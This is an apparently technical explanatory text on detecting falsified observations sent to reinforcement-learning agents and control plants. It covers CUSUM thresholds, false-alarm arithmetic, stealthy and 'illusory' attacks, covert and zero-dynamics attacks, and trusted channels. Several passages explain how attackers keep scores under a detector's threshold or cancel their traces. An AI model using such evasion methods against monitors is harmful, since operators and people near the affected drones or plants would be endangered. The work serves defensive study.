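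The designer chooses the bias, b, first. Murguia and Ruths scale the squared residuals so that the score averages m during normal operation, where m is the number of sensor readings, and prove that b should be larger than m. With a smaller bias, S drifts upwards during normal operation and eventually causes a false alarm, however high τ is. A bias just above m makes the check sensitive to small changes, while a much larger one can hide an attack.

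The threshold then sets the false-alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths found no exact formula for it, so they divide the range from zero to τ into narrow bands and calculate how likely S is to move from one band to another in a single step. From these probabilities they calculate the average number of steps before a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate per step is one divided by that number. They then adjust τ until the rate matches the one they want.

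Their calculation assumes a linear system with normally distributed noise. A neural world model doesn't meet those assumptions, but the designer can run the rule on clean recordings with different thresholds and count the alarms. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), a study of attacks on water networks, uses this approach to set both the bias and the threshold from historical data.

### False alarms per step, per episode and per hour

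Researchers report false-alarm rates in different units, and the unit makes a great difference. Franzmeyer and colleagues allowed false alarms in 3 per cent of episodes, and their running and hopping robots had episodes of 300 steps. If the steps are independent and each has a probability p of causing a false alarm, then

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.97

and p is about 0.0001, or one false alarm in 10,000 steps. In the other direction, a rate of 1 per cent per step sounds strict, but it would produce at least one false alarm in 95 per cent of 300-step episodes.

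How often false alarms occur also depends on how fast the agent runs. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, a robot that acts 50 times a second would stop needlessly about every 200 seconds. A drone that checks its position once a second would fly for almost three hours between false alarms.

The conversion is only a first estimate because real steps are not independent. A robot's prediction errors tend to cluster, for instance when it lands, so several false alarms may fall in the same episode. The designer should therefore count false alarms on complete recordings.

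In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues recommend reporting the expected time between false alarms. They estimate this by dividing the length of a clean recording by the number of alarms the rule raises during it. An operator can plan for one false alarm an hour more easily than for a probability per decision, especially since a rule like CUSUM can wait for more evidence before it decides.

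### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a delivery company makes 1,000 drone flights a day and an attacker targets one of them. The check catches 95 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 3 per cent of normal flights. The 999 normal flights produce about 30 false alarms a day, while the attacked flight produces an average of 0.95 real alarms, so only about 3 per cent of all alarms are real.

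People tend to expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*. The table shows how the share changes if the check still catches 95 per cent of attacks.

| False-alarm rate per flight | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate must therefore fall to about 0.1 per cent, one-thirtieth of the rate in Franzmeyer and colleagues' tests. The 95 per cent detection rate would probably fall too. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) shows this trade-off in simulations, where raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more attacks undetected.

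Raising the threshold causes fewer missed attacks when attacked scores lie far above normal ones. With normally distributed residuals and 300 steps per flight, cutting the false-alarm rate from 3 to 0.1 per cent of flights raises the single-step threshold only from about 3.9 to 4.7 standard deviations, or from 12 to 14 metres for the drone. That increase would make little difference against an attacker who causes 50-metre jumps. But real sensors often produce more extreme errors than a normal distribution predicts, and the threshold then has to rise further.

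### The cost of needless stops

A check can be useful even if few of its alarms are real. In the example, the company accepts about 32 needless stops for each attack it catches. If a stop takes ten minutes and an attack destroys a drone and its parcel, the check may be worthwhile. But this assumes that someone responds properly to every alarm, and staff who find nothing wrong 97 times out of 100 may stop looking carefully. Human review and test actions also have drawbacks.

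Some stops are also dangerous. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which a control system responded to an alarm by ignoring its sensors and estimating the plant's state from its own commands. The researchers judged that system by whether a false alarm could ever drive the plant into an unsafe state. For a drone above a crowd, whether a false alarm can create danger matters more than how many false alarms occur, and that depends as much on what the drone does after an alarm as on the threshold.

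### Detection delay

*Detection delay* is the time between the first false observation and the alarm. With CUSUM, it is roughly

τ / (average score under attack − b)

If the average attacked score in the worked example is 0.8, the delay is 0.8 / 0.3, or about three steps. If the attacker keeps the average at 0.6, the delay is eight steps, and at 0.51 it is 80. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second and checks its position every second would travel 45 metres, 120 metres and 1.2 kilometres respectively on false positions.

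Doubling the threshold τ roughly doubles the detection delay. *OT-DETECT* (2026), which describes a detector for attacks on physical control systems, proves an upper bound on the detector's average delay that grows in proportion to τ. The time between false alarms usually grows faster than the delay, because it tends to increase exponentially with τ when scores are independent and rarely extreme. A designer can therefore often make false alarms much rarer by accepting a few more steps of delay.

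Even those few steps can be too many. In the lava world, the minimum-norm attacker needed only one false observation to send the agent into the lava, so an alarm at the third would have come too late. A designer can run both rules on the same scores, with a high single-step threshold to catch sudden jumps and CUSUM to catch smaller, persistent errors. False alarms from both rules then count towards the total.

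Published detection delays can be misleading, because many cover only the attacks that the detector caught. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) shows this for a different task, detecting when a language model starts to make things up. Of its 2,700 test texts, 943 contained at least one made-up passage. At the strictest of three false-alarm limits, the best detector caught only 19 per cent of cases, with an average delay of 9.0 tokens (words or parts of words). At the loosest limit, it caught 32 per cent, with an average delay of 13.3 tokens. The delay was probably shorter at the strictest limit because the detector caught only the easiest cases.

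The study therefore also calculates a delay that includes misses, counting each one as lasting until the end of the text. The same correction suits attacks on sensors, since a missed attack can continue until the episode ends.

### Computation, clean data and retraining

CUSUM itself needs almost no computation. It stores one number and performs an addition, a subtraction and two comparisons at each step. The model that produces the scores uses nearly all the computation. A designer can reduce the total by running a computationally heavy check only when a lighter one finds something suspicious. *SafeDream* does something similar with a second, lower threshold. When the running total lies between the two thresholds, the system simulates how the conversation might continue before it decides.

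Clean data can be much harder to obtain than computation. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, a designer needs about 3,000 clean flights without a false alarm. At 20 minutes a flight, that is 1,000 hours in the air. A company with 1,000 flights a day can collect them in three days, but a single drone that flies ten times a day would need ten months. These flights need to be separate from the training data, because a model usually predicts the data it was trained on better than new data.

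The data must also be free of attacks, which is hard to guarantee with recordings from normal operation. If one flight a day is under attack, three days of recordings contain three attacked flights, enough to distort a threshold that only three of the 3,000 flights should exceed.

Whenever a new battery or a change of season alters the normal scores, the designer has to collect new data, retrain the model and set the threshold again. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a threshold for monitoring groups of interacting agents that adjusts continuously to keep the long-run false-alarm rate at a chosen level. This saves work, but an attacker who raises the scores slowly enough could cause the threshold to rise with them and so avoid detection.

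### Attacks that stay below the threshold

An adaptive attacker can do better than hold every score at the bias. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker who first pushes S up to τ and then keeps it there. In the worked example, the attacker could start with a score of 1.3, which brings S to exactly 0.8, and then hold every later score at 0.5.

The attacker can also alternate between attacking and waiting. A score of 1.2 followed by two of 0.1 takes S to 0.7, then 0.3, then zero, and the attacker can repeat the pattern indefinitely. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out that CUSUM is weak here because its design assumes that an attack continues once it has begun. The same paper notes that strict limits on false alarms help such attackers, because they force the designer to set a high threshold,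 which leaves room for larger bursts. A company that lowers its false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent to make its alarms believable therefore also makes these attacks harder to detect.

The randomness monitor closes part of the gap by checking the direction of the residuals. Normal errors fall on both sides of the prediction in no particular order, whereas an attacker who wants to move a drone east has to keep pushing the errors in one direction. Adding this test to CUSUM prevents the attacker from holding the error on one side, but an attacker who knows about the test can design a sequence of errors that looks random.

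### Measuring the damage an undetected attacker can do

Detection rate is of little use for judging a detector against attackers who know how to avoid its alarm. Urbina and colleagues showed this on a room-sized water-treatment plant. They built a simple linear model of the water's acidity and ran both a single-step test and CUSUM on its residuals. CUSUM detected every attack they tried at first, including one on a pump that the single-step test missed. They then assumed an attacker who knew the model, the rule and the threshold, and who always chose the most harmful false reading that would not raise an alarm. By definition, the detection rate against this attacker is zero for any detector.

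They therefore measured how much damage the attacker could do without detection. Their measure compares the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time with the expected time between false alarms. The procedure has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a quantity that matters for safety, such as the water level in a tank.
2. For a given threshold, the designer computes the most harmful attack that stays below it and records how far that attack moves the quantity per unit of time.
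3. The designer runs the same threshold on clean data and calculates the average time between false alarms.
4. The designer repeats this for other thresholds and plots the results as a curve.

If one detector's curve lies below another's, it allows less damage for the same number of false alarms.

Urbina and colleagues applied the measure to a tank in which the controller closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres. The tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so to cause an overflow the attacker had to make the reported level lag 0.3 metres behind the real one. They ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average, and counted false alarms over eight hours of normal operation. With the single-step test, preventing a large spill required a threshold so low that false alarms became very frequent. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented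 the overflow.

That means two or three false alarms in an eight-hour shift, which Urbina and colleagues considered tolerable. It may be tolerable in a plant with an operator on duty, but less so for a drone that has to land after each alarm. The estimate is also rough, because it comes from a single eight-hour recording, long enough for only two or three alarms at that rate.

CUSUM did better because it allows the attacker only small errors after the first step. Under a single-step rule, the attacker can add an error as large as the threshold at every step. Under CUSUM, the attacker can add one large error at the start, but afterwards only an error equal to the bias at each step. Raising τ makes the first error larger but doesn't change the later ones. CUSUM also did better on data from a large working water facility and in simulations of a power grid, except at extremely low thresholds.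 Still, the great majority of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used single-step tests.

The bias can't be smaller than the model's normal error, so a more accurate model leaves the attacker less room to act undetected. In the acidity tests, the attacker's goal was to push the water's pH below 5, which damages the plant's filters and pipes. This took an undetected attacker more than five minutes with the most accurate of three models, and less than three minutes with the other two. None of the models could prevent it given enough time, but the most accurate one left a few more minutes for someone to notice the attack by other means.

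The system as well as the detector determines whether the damage has an upper limit. Murguia and Ruths proved that if disturbances die out by themselves, as when a heated tank cools back to its normal temperature, an undetected attacker can cause only a limited error in the system's estimate of its state. If disturbances grow by themselves, as with a pole balanced on a cart, the error can grow without limit while every score stays below the threshold.

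The measure also works only if more damaging attacks produce larger residuals. Urbina and colleagues describe an attacker who controls all of a plant's sensors and actuators and can drive the plant into any state while reporting exactly what the model predicts. The residuals then contain only ordinary noise, so lowering the threshold just produces more false alarms.

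## False observations that no model check can detect

The last attacker in Urbina and colleagues' study reported exactly what the plant's model predicted, and no threshold could expose the attack. Every realism check based on observations is a rule that takes what the agent has observed and done and returns "alarm" or "no alarm". If an attack leaves the probabilities of all possible observations unchanged, the rule raises an alarm equally often with and without the attack. The same is true of a larger network or a human observer working from the same observations.

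### Measuring how much an attack changes the observations

The agent's *history* is its sequence of observations and actions in an episode, without rewards. Histories follow one probability distribution, P₀, when there is no attack and another, P₁, when there is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two differ:

KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) = the average of ln[P₀(h) / P₁(h)] over unattacked histories h

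The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the attack makes normal histories rarer. It is infinite if some history that normally occurs never occurs under attack.

Franzmeyer and colleagues define an *ε-illusory attack* as one that reduces the victim's reward while keeping this divergence at or below a chosen number ε. A perfect illusory attack is the case ε = 0.

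An attack can follow the rules of the environment and still not be perfect, as the lava world shows. In the version with a random start, the illusory attacker made every episode appear to start at the top. No single episode broke the rules, but an agent that remembered earlier episodes could have become suspicious, since six top starts in a row have a 1 in 64 chance without an attack. Histories that start at the bottom never occur under this attack, so the divergence is infinite.

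Swapping the two starts would make the attack perfect. The agent would observe a top start when it was at the bottom and a bottom start when it was at the top, and each would still appear in half of all episodes. An agent that was really at the top would try to move up a row and bump into the outer wall. If bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it is, it would then continue along the top row to the goal and lose no reward. In the other half of episodes, it would walk into the lava. Its average reward would fall from 1 to 0, and it could not tell why from its observations.

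The 2023 preprint of *Illusory Attacks* also proves that an agent cannot tell from its observations and rewards alone that it is being attacked. For any fixed attacker strategy, some POMDP without an attacker produces the same observations and rewards. The proof combines the true state and the attacker's report into one larger state, and the agent observes only the report. The agent can therefore notice only that its environment differs from the one it knows, and only if it already knows the unattacked environment.

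### Three tests for an ideal detector

Suppose a detector had unlimited data and computing time. For an environment that is an MDP, the preprint proves that three tests would be enough to establish whether the observations follow the same process as in the unattacked environment:

1. The detector checks that every observation belongs to the normal observation space. A delivery drone's altimeter reading of 40 metres below the ground would fail.
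2. It checks that each observation follows the previous observation and action with the normal probability. The diagonal jump in the lava world would fail. The first observation also has to occur with its normal probability, so the attack that made every episode start at the top would fail too.
3. It checks that earlier observations add nothing to what the latest observation and action already predict about the next one. In the preprint's six-state environment, where state E always followed an earlier visit to B, the observations would pass the first two tests and fail this one.

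A perfect illusory attack passes all three tests. Most imperfect attacks would fail at least one given enough data, but a real detector has a limited number of recordings. The third test is the hardest to run because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. With ten possible observations at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten observations, too many to record each one often enough to estimate its effect.

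The third test also needs adjusting for a POMDP. A drone without a wind sensor can learn about the wind from how it has drifted over the last minute, so its observations depend on the past even when nobody is interfering. The detector then has to check whether this dependence is normal.

### The most any detector can catch

The divergence sets an upper limit on detection. Let α be the false-alarm rate and β the share of attacks that the detector misses, so that it catches a share 1 − β. Franzmeyer and colleagues use the bound

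d(α, β) ≤ KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) ≤ ε

where

d(α, β) = α ln[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α) / β]

The quantity d(α, β) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the detector's alarm probabilities without an attack and under attack. The bound holds because the detector reduces a whole history to a single yes or no, and discarding information can't make two distributions easier to tell apart.

If the false-alarm rate is 3 per cent and ε = 0.01, a detector that caught 10 per cent of attacked episodes would give a d of about 0.037, well above ε. At 6 per cent, d is just under 0.01, so no detector with this false-alarm rate can catch more than about 6 per cent of these attacks.

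Evidence accumulates if the attacker keeps attacking. The divergences of independent episodes add up, so a detector that makes one decision about 100 attacked episodes can use a total divergence of up to 1. The table gives the limits when each decision has a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm.

| Attacked episodes judged together | Limit with ε = 0.01 | Limit with ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
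| 10 | 17% | 3% |
| 100 | 69% | 3% |
| 300 | 96% | 3% |

An attacker with a small but positive ε therefore faces a growing risk of detection the longer it attacks the same drone, whereas a perfect attacker does not. However, the defender has to know which episodes to judge together. If the attacker picks one of the delivery company's 1,000 daily flights at random each day, then after 100 days the 100 attacked flights are scattered among about 100,000, and judging them all together weakens the evidence.

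These limits are upper bounds, so even the best possible detector may do worse. Lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, where about half of the delivery company's alarms would be real, the limit for a single episode with ε = 0.01 is only about 1.4 per cent.

Some falsifications can also be blatant even when ε is small. If an attacker left 99 per cent of episodes alone and sent impossible observations in the remaining 1 per cent, the divergence would be only about 0.01. A detector might catch every blatant case, but its detection rate across all episodes would still be low because those cases are so rare. A company could lose one drone in a hundred this way, even if the attack was easy to recognise afterwards.

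### A one-step example

An attacker usually does less damage if it has to avoid detection. Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step episode in which the environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses between two actions, each of which is correct in one state. Its average reward is 1 without an attack, 0 under an attack that ignores detection and 1/6 under a perfect illusory attack.

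These averages fit a reward of 2 for the correct action in A, 1/2 for the correct action in B, and nothing for a wrong action. Without an attack the agent is always right and earns

1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

The attacker who ignores detection always reports the other state, so the agent is always wrong. But the agent then observes A in two-thirds of episodes instead of one-third, or about 20 times in 30 episodes instead of about 10. A rule that raises an alarm when A appears 16 or more times in those 30 episodes would catch the attack about 96 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent.

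A perfect attacker has to report A in exactly one-third of episodes. The most harmful way to do this is to report B whenever the true state is A, and to report A in half of the episodes in which the true state is B. In the other half, the attacker has to report B truthfully to keep the totals right. The agent chooses correctly only in those truthful episodes, which make up one-third of the total, and earns

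1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

The attacker gives up this sixth of a point in exchange for observations that look normal however many episodes the agent collects.

The agent can still protect itself without detecting anything. If it ignores its sensor and always chooses the action that is correct in A, it earns 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 whatever the attacker reports. If q is the chance that the perfect attacker is at work, trusting the sensor earns

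(1 − q) × 1 + q × 1/6 = 1 − 5q/6

This falls below 2/3 when q exceeds 0.4, so the agent should ignore the sensor once it considers an attack more likely than that. It can never learn from its observations whether q is 0.01 or 0.9, so it has to estimate q from other sources, such as intelligence about attackers in the area or reports from other drones.

If the agent were certain of the attack and of the attacker's exact strategy, it could earn 5/6 by reversing its choices. But the attacker could respond by changing the reports, so only 2/3 is guaranteed.

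### Results in simulation

The published version of *Illusory Attacks* tested ε-illusory attacks against the same PEDM-based detector that caught most of the benchmark attacks. At a budget of 0.2, the detector raised alarms in 0, 1.56, 3.6 and 3.7 per cent of attacked episodes in the four tasks, compared with 2.8 to 3.2 per cent of unattacked ones. The rates in two tasks were slightly above the normal range, but not by enough to be useful in practice. The attacks were still very harmful. In CartPole, they cut the victim's reward from 500 to 11.

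The 2023 preprint reports results for perfect illusory attacks, with the smaller world model as the detector. Each false episode started from the mirror image of the true starting state, which was just as likely, and then followed the simulator's normal physics. A pole leaning left appeared to lean right, so the victim pushed the cart the wrong way.

| Task | Reward without attack | Reward under perfect illusory attack | Alarms without attack (% of episodes) | Alarms under attack (% of episodes) |
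|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189.4 | −1,204.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| CartPole | 500.0 | 30.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,594.6 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Hopper | 958.1 | 679.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

As the theory predicts, the detector's alarm rate was the same in both conditions apart from small random differences. The damage varied much more between robots, with HalfCheetah, the running robot, losing almost all its reward and the hopping robot losing only 29 per cent. The SA-MDP attack, which is not designed to avoid detection, reduced the hopping robot's reward to −761.5 at a budget of 0.2.

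Perfect attacks are less harmful in some tasks because the victim's actions also have to look normal. The victim responds to a believable episode as it was trained to, so the attacker can only cause ordinary actions at the wrong time or place. Turning left at the wrong moment, for example, is catastrophic beside a cliff but harmless in an empty field.

More tolerant policies didn't help against perfect attacks. On the scale where 100 per cent roughly corresponds to the most damaging attack, perfect attacks averaged 57 per cent against an undefended victim, 63 per cent against randomised smoothing, and 65 and 66 per cent against two forms of adversarial training, one of which used an illusory attacker. Smoothing assumes that the true observation is close to the reported one. In a perfect illusory attack the true state may be completely different, so small adjustments to the reported observation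 don't bring the agent any closer to it.

No detector that relies on observations can catch a perfect attack, because the false episodes are constructed to have the same distribution as real ones. The published tests of ε-illusory attacks show that one good detector failed, but they don't rule out a better one. This may be why Franzmeyer and colleagues call for both better anomaly detectors and defences at the level of hardware and whole systems. Better detectors can reduce the damage from attacks with a positive ε, but only restricting what the attacker can reach will help against perfect attacks, where ε is zero.

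### What the attacker needs

A perfect illusory attack has demanding requirements, and a designer who can keep the attacker from meeting one of them can often prevent the attack or make it detectable.

The attacker has to control every channel that could reveal the difference. In the second gridworld in Franzmeyer and colleagues' workshop paper, the agent used a red and a blue landmark to find an unmarked goal. The attacker could change only the landmarks' reported positions, and it shifted both in the same direction to lure the agent to the cell north-west of the goal. The landmarks stayed consistent with each other, but their distances from the walls changed, so an agent with an accurate model could have noticed the shift and navigated by the walls.

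The attacker also has to know the environment's dynamics, and we can estimate how accurately. Suppose the drone's position residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of three metres, and a flight has 300 steps. If an error in the attacker's simulation shifts the average residual 30 centimetres east, the shift is far too small to notice at any single step. Over the whole flight, it adds up to a divergence of 1.5, and an ideal detector with a 3 per cent false-alarm rate would catch about 44 per cent of these flights. To keep ε at 0.01, the attacker would have to reduce the average error to about 2.5 centimetres.

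The precision this attack needs is hard to achieve outside a simulator, but the ideal detector needs it too. A defender whose world model is wrong by 30 centimetres on average can't treat an error of that size as evidence of an attack. The defender has the advantage of collecting data from its own drone, but an attacker with a long record of intercepted flights may have data that are almost as good.

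A third requirement is that the agent doesn't receive its true reward. In the one-step example, an agent that acts correctly earns zero only when it is under attack. The perfect attacker makes it earn zero in two-thirds of episodes, so an agent that received its true reward would usually detect the attack within two or three episodes.

Finally, an undetectable attack can only do harm if the task depends on the observations. The 2023 preprint describes two versions of a small environment in which the agent starts in one of two equally likely states and has to reach a particular state within two steps. In the first version, swapping the reported starting states is a perfect illusory attack. In the second, the attacker can still falsify the observations without detection, but an agent that always goes up and then right succeeds from either start.

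The lava world allows the same defence if bumping into the outer wall is harmless. An agent that always moves forward, turns left, moves forward, turns right and moves forward again reaches the goal from both starting cells. This route is longer than necessary from the top-left cell, but the agent never needs to observe its position. Few useful tasks can be done without observations, but a designer can sometimes make the most dangerous part of a task depend less on the exposed sensors. For example, a drone that climbs to a safe height before every turn relies less on knowing exactly where the buildings are.

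### Undetectable attacks in control theory

Control engineers had found a similar limit before researchers in reinforcement learning did. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied plants with linear dynamics, in which the effects of different inputs simply add up. Their attacker knows the complete state of the plant at all times and can alter both the plant and the sensor readings. They call an attack undetectable if the readings match those of some normal run, possibly from a different starting state:

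y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t

Here y is the sensor readings, x₁ is the true starting state, u is the attack signal, and x₂ is the starting state of the normal run that the readings match.

The original illusory attack in the lava world, which reported the agent one row too high at every step, meets this definition because its observations match a normal run from the top-left cell. In a perfect illusory attack, the apparent starting states must also occur with their normal probabilities. Knowledge of the starting state can therefore help the defender. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) studies defenders who have such knowledge, and notes that defenders without it cannot detect one well-known kind of attack, the *zero-dynamics attack*.

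A zero-dynamics attack exploits motions of the plant that the sensors don't register. If a single sensor reports the total weight of two connected water tanks, for example, an attacker can pump water from one to the other without changing the reading until one overflows. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attack on a linear plant is undetectable to a monitor with a perfect model if and only if it produces only hidden motions like this. An attacker who can also alter some of the readings can hide motions that those sensors would otherwise have revealed. Designers can calculate whether a plant with a given set of exposed sensors and actuators has any hidden motions. If it has none, no attack on those sensors and actuators is undetectable in this sense.

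Their results also rank three kinds of monitor. A *static* monitor, which examines each moment separately, can't detect an attack that changes only the plant's motion. A *dynamic* monitor uses a model to compare readings across time and is much harder to deceive. An *active* monitor also injects test signals that the attacker doesn't know about. These signals expose replay attacks but don't help against the worst possible attacker. In a linear plant, a test signal changes the readings by the same amount with or without an attack, so an attack that was undetectable without the signal remains undetectable.

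The same argument applies to plants with random noise. Any attack that is undetectable without noise is also undetectable with it. Noise can only make more undetectable attacks possible, because the attacker can add errors that match the noise's normal statistics. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed undetectable attacks that destabilised a simulated power grid with three generators and stole water from the reservoir of a simulated supply network.

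The closest relative of the perfect illusory attack is the *covert attack*, which *Application of the unified control and detection framework to detecting stealthy integrity* (2021) attributes to Smith (2015). The attacker changes the commands to the plant's actuators and then subtracts the effect from the sensor readings:

a_y = −G a_u

where a_u is the change to the commands, G describes how the plant's readings respond to commands, and a_y is the change to the readings. The controller receives exactly the readings it would have received without an attack. Because the cancellation works for any a_u, the readings place no limit on the damage.

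Stuxnet used a cruder version of the same idea, a replay attack. According to the same paper, a replay attack relies on the plant being in a steady state, so that past readings approximately match present ones. A covert attack does not need a steady state because its false readings respond to the controller's commands.

In the control literature, *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (2018) calls an attack "perfectly undetectable" if it leaves no trace in the sensor measurements. This standard is stricter than the one for a perfect illusory attack, which changes individual observations but not their statistics. The covert attacker can meet the stricter standard because it damages the plant directly through the actuators, whereas an observation-space attacker can do harm only by changing what the agent observes.

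*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* describes covert attacks as provably undetectable when the attacker knows the plant, the controller and the detector completely. It treats complete knowledge as a worst case, since real attackers may know only part of the system or nothing at all. The proof also requires the attacker to have access to the sensors. *An Online Approach to Cyberattack Detection and Localization in Smart Grid* (2021) extends the definition of a covert attack to nonlinear systems. In this attack, the attacker simulates how a generator would normally behave and reports the simulated readings. But the paper assumes that the attacker can reach only one power plant at a time. The generator's real behaviour still affects the rest of the grid, where the attacker can't alter the sensors.

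Recent work tries to deny the attacker knowledge or access. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) detects zero-dynamics attacks by adding auxiliary systems, or extra dynamics, to the plant. These may expose an attack that would be invisible in the original plant. This protection probably lasts only until the attacker learns how the auxiliary systems behave, because the same theorem applies to the extended plant.

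*A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the exact conditions under which an attacker who controls only some of the sensors can hide any change to the actuators. When those conditions don't hold, the attacker may still find a particular change that doesn't affect the other sensors. A designer who protects one sensor therefore has to check that harmful changes in the plant would affect that sensor's reading. A tamper-proof thermometer in the drone's battery compartment, for example, would be of little use for detecting a false position.

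## Protecting a channel that the attacker cannot alter

A perfect illusory attack is undetectable only if the attacker controls every observation that could expose it. A designer can prevent this by putting some sensors out of the attacker's reach. In their workshop paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues use the term *realism feedback* for the information from such a *trusted channel* and conclude that agents need this feedback to withstand illusory attacks.

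### How a trusted channel limits an attacker

Realism feedback divides each observation into a part that the attacker can change and a trusted part that it can't. The trusted part still reflects the real world, so the attacker has to choose false readings that are consistent with it at every step. This gets harder as the episode goes on, because the agent acts on the false readings and the trusted part shows the real results.

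In the workshop paper's landmark gridworld, the walls were the trusted channel. At each step, the attacker could move the reported position of each of the two landmarks by up to one cell in each direction, and it learned to shift both to the north-west.

If the red landmark normally stands three cells from the west wall, it appears only two cells away after the shift. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that a policy relying on the walls would work, but they did not train one. Such a policy would also need the landmarks to have fixed positions. If they stood somewhere new in every episode, two cells from the wall would be as normal as three, and the agent could not use the walls to detect the shift.

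The one-step example from the previous section shows how accurate a trusted sensor has to be. State A occurs in one-third of episodes and state B in the rest. A correct action earns a reward of 2 in A and 1/2 in B. A perfect illusory attack cuts the average reward from 1 to 1/6.

Suppose the agent gets a second sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time, and that the attacker can read this sensor but not alter it. In 300 episodes, the trusted sensor indicates A about 110 times, and A is the true state in 90 of them. To keep the statistics normal, the attacker has to report A in 90 of these 110 episodes and B in 20. It can therefore misreport A as B only 20 times, and the agent still acts correctly in the other 70 episodes in which the state is A. The same calculation for the 190 episodes in which the trusted sensor indicates B leaves 170 correct actions there. The average reward is

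(70 × 2 + 170 × 1/2) / 300 = 0.75

The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies. The last column gives the best reward the agent can earn by ignoring the exposed sensor.

| Accuracy of trusted sensor | Reward under attack if the agent follows the exposed sensor | Reward if the agent ignores the exposed sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
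| 90% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A trusted sensor that is right 60 per cent of the time gives no protection here. The agent still can't earn more than the 2/3 it gets by always choosing the action for A.

This result changes if the attacker can't read the trusted sensor. The attacker then doesn't know which false reports would match it, so any false report makes the two sensors agree less often than normal. With the 60 per cent sensor, they agree in 60 per cent of normal episodes but in only 47 per cent under the original perfect attack. An agent that counted agreements could detect the attack 95 per cent of the time after about 170 episodes, with a 3 per cent false-alarm rate. With a 90 per cent sensor, it would need about ten episodes. A designer who protects a channel from alteration therefore has good reason to encrypt it too.

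### The protected-channel experiment

The 2023 preprint of *Illusory Attacks* tested a trusted channel in CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The agent observes four numbers: the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the cart's position and velocity. Franzmeyer and colleagues protected either the two pole readings or the two cart readings and let the attacker falsify the other two. They compared an ordinary agent with one that had trained alongside an illusory attacker. An agent earns one point for each step it keeps the pole up, and without an attack it earns 500.

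| Trusted readings | Ordinary agent | Agent trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 9.8 | 182.4 |
| Cart | 8.8 | 15.5 |

The trusted readings did not help the ordinary agent, which scored about the same as the 9 points it earned under the SA-MDP attack with no protected channel. It had learned to act on all four readings together, so false cart readings were enough to make it drop the pole even though its pole readings were correct. A trusted channel helps only if the policy has learned to rely on it when the readings conflict.

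The channel must also carry information the task needs. The trained agent earned almost 12 times as much reward with trusted pole readings as with trusted cart readings. Balancing a pole depends mostly on which way it is leaning, and the cart's motion shows very little of that. In the standard version of the task, the pole has a tenth of the cart's mass, and a five-degree lean changes the cart's acceleration by less than 1 per cent as much as one push does. If an attacker reported the pole as leaning the opposite way, the cart would still respond to each push almost exactly as the agent expected.

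The best score was only 36 per cent of normal. One possible reason is that an episode also ends when the cart runs off its track, and the pole readings, the only ones the agent can rely on, don't give the cart's position.

This is thin evidence for a defence that the workshop paper presents as so important. The experiment covers one simple task, the preprint doesn't specify which attack or attack budget produced these scores, and the published version omits the experiment. The large gap between the pole and the cart is probably real, but the exact scores are a poor guide to how much a trusted channel would help a drone.

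### How many sensors are enough

A designer who can't guarantee that any one sensor is safe can install several and compare them. Suppose a drone has two altimeters, one reading 40 metres and the other 90. At least one must be wrong, but the readings don't show which. If a third altimeter reads 40, the reading of 90 must be the wrong one, as long as at most one of the three is false. With four altimeters, of which up to two may be false, a two-to-two split again doesn't show which readings are wrong.

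Control engineers have extended this rule to sensors that measure different things. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) studied plants with linear dynamics in which an attacker can make up to s sensors report anything, and the defender knows the dynamics but not which sensors are under attack. They proved that the defender can work out the true state if and only if, for any two different states, more than 2s sensors would at some point give different readings.

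The number is 2s because an attacker who can change s sensors can make two states indistinguishable when their readings differ in exactly 2s sensors. If the plant is in the first state, the attacker can change s of those sensors to match the second. If the plant is in the second state, the attacker can change the other s to match the first. The defender receives the same readings in both cases.

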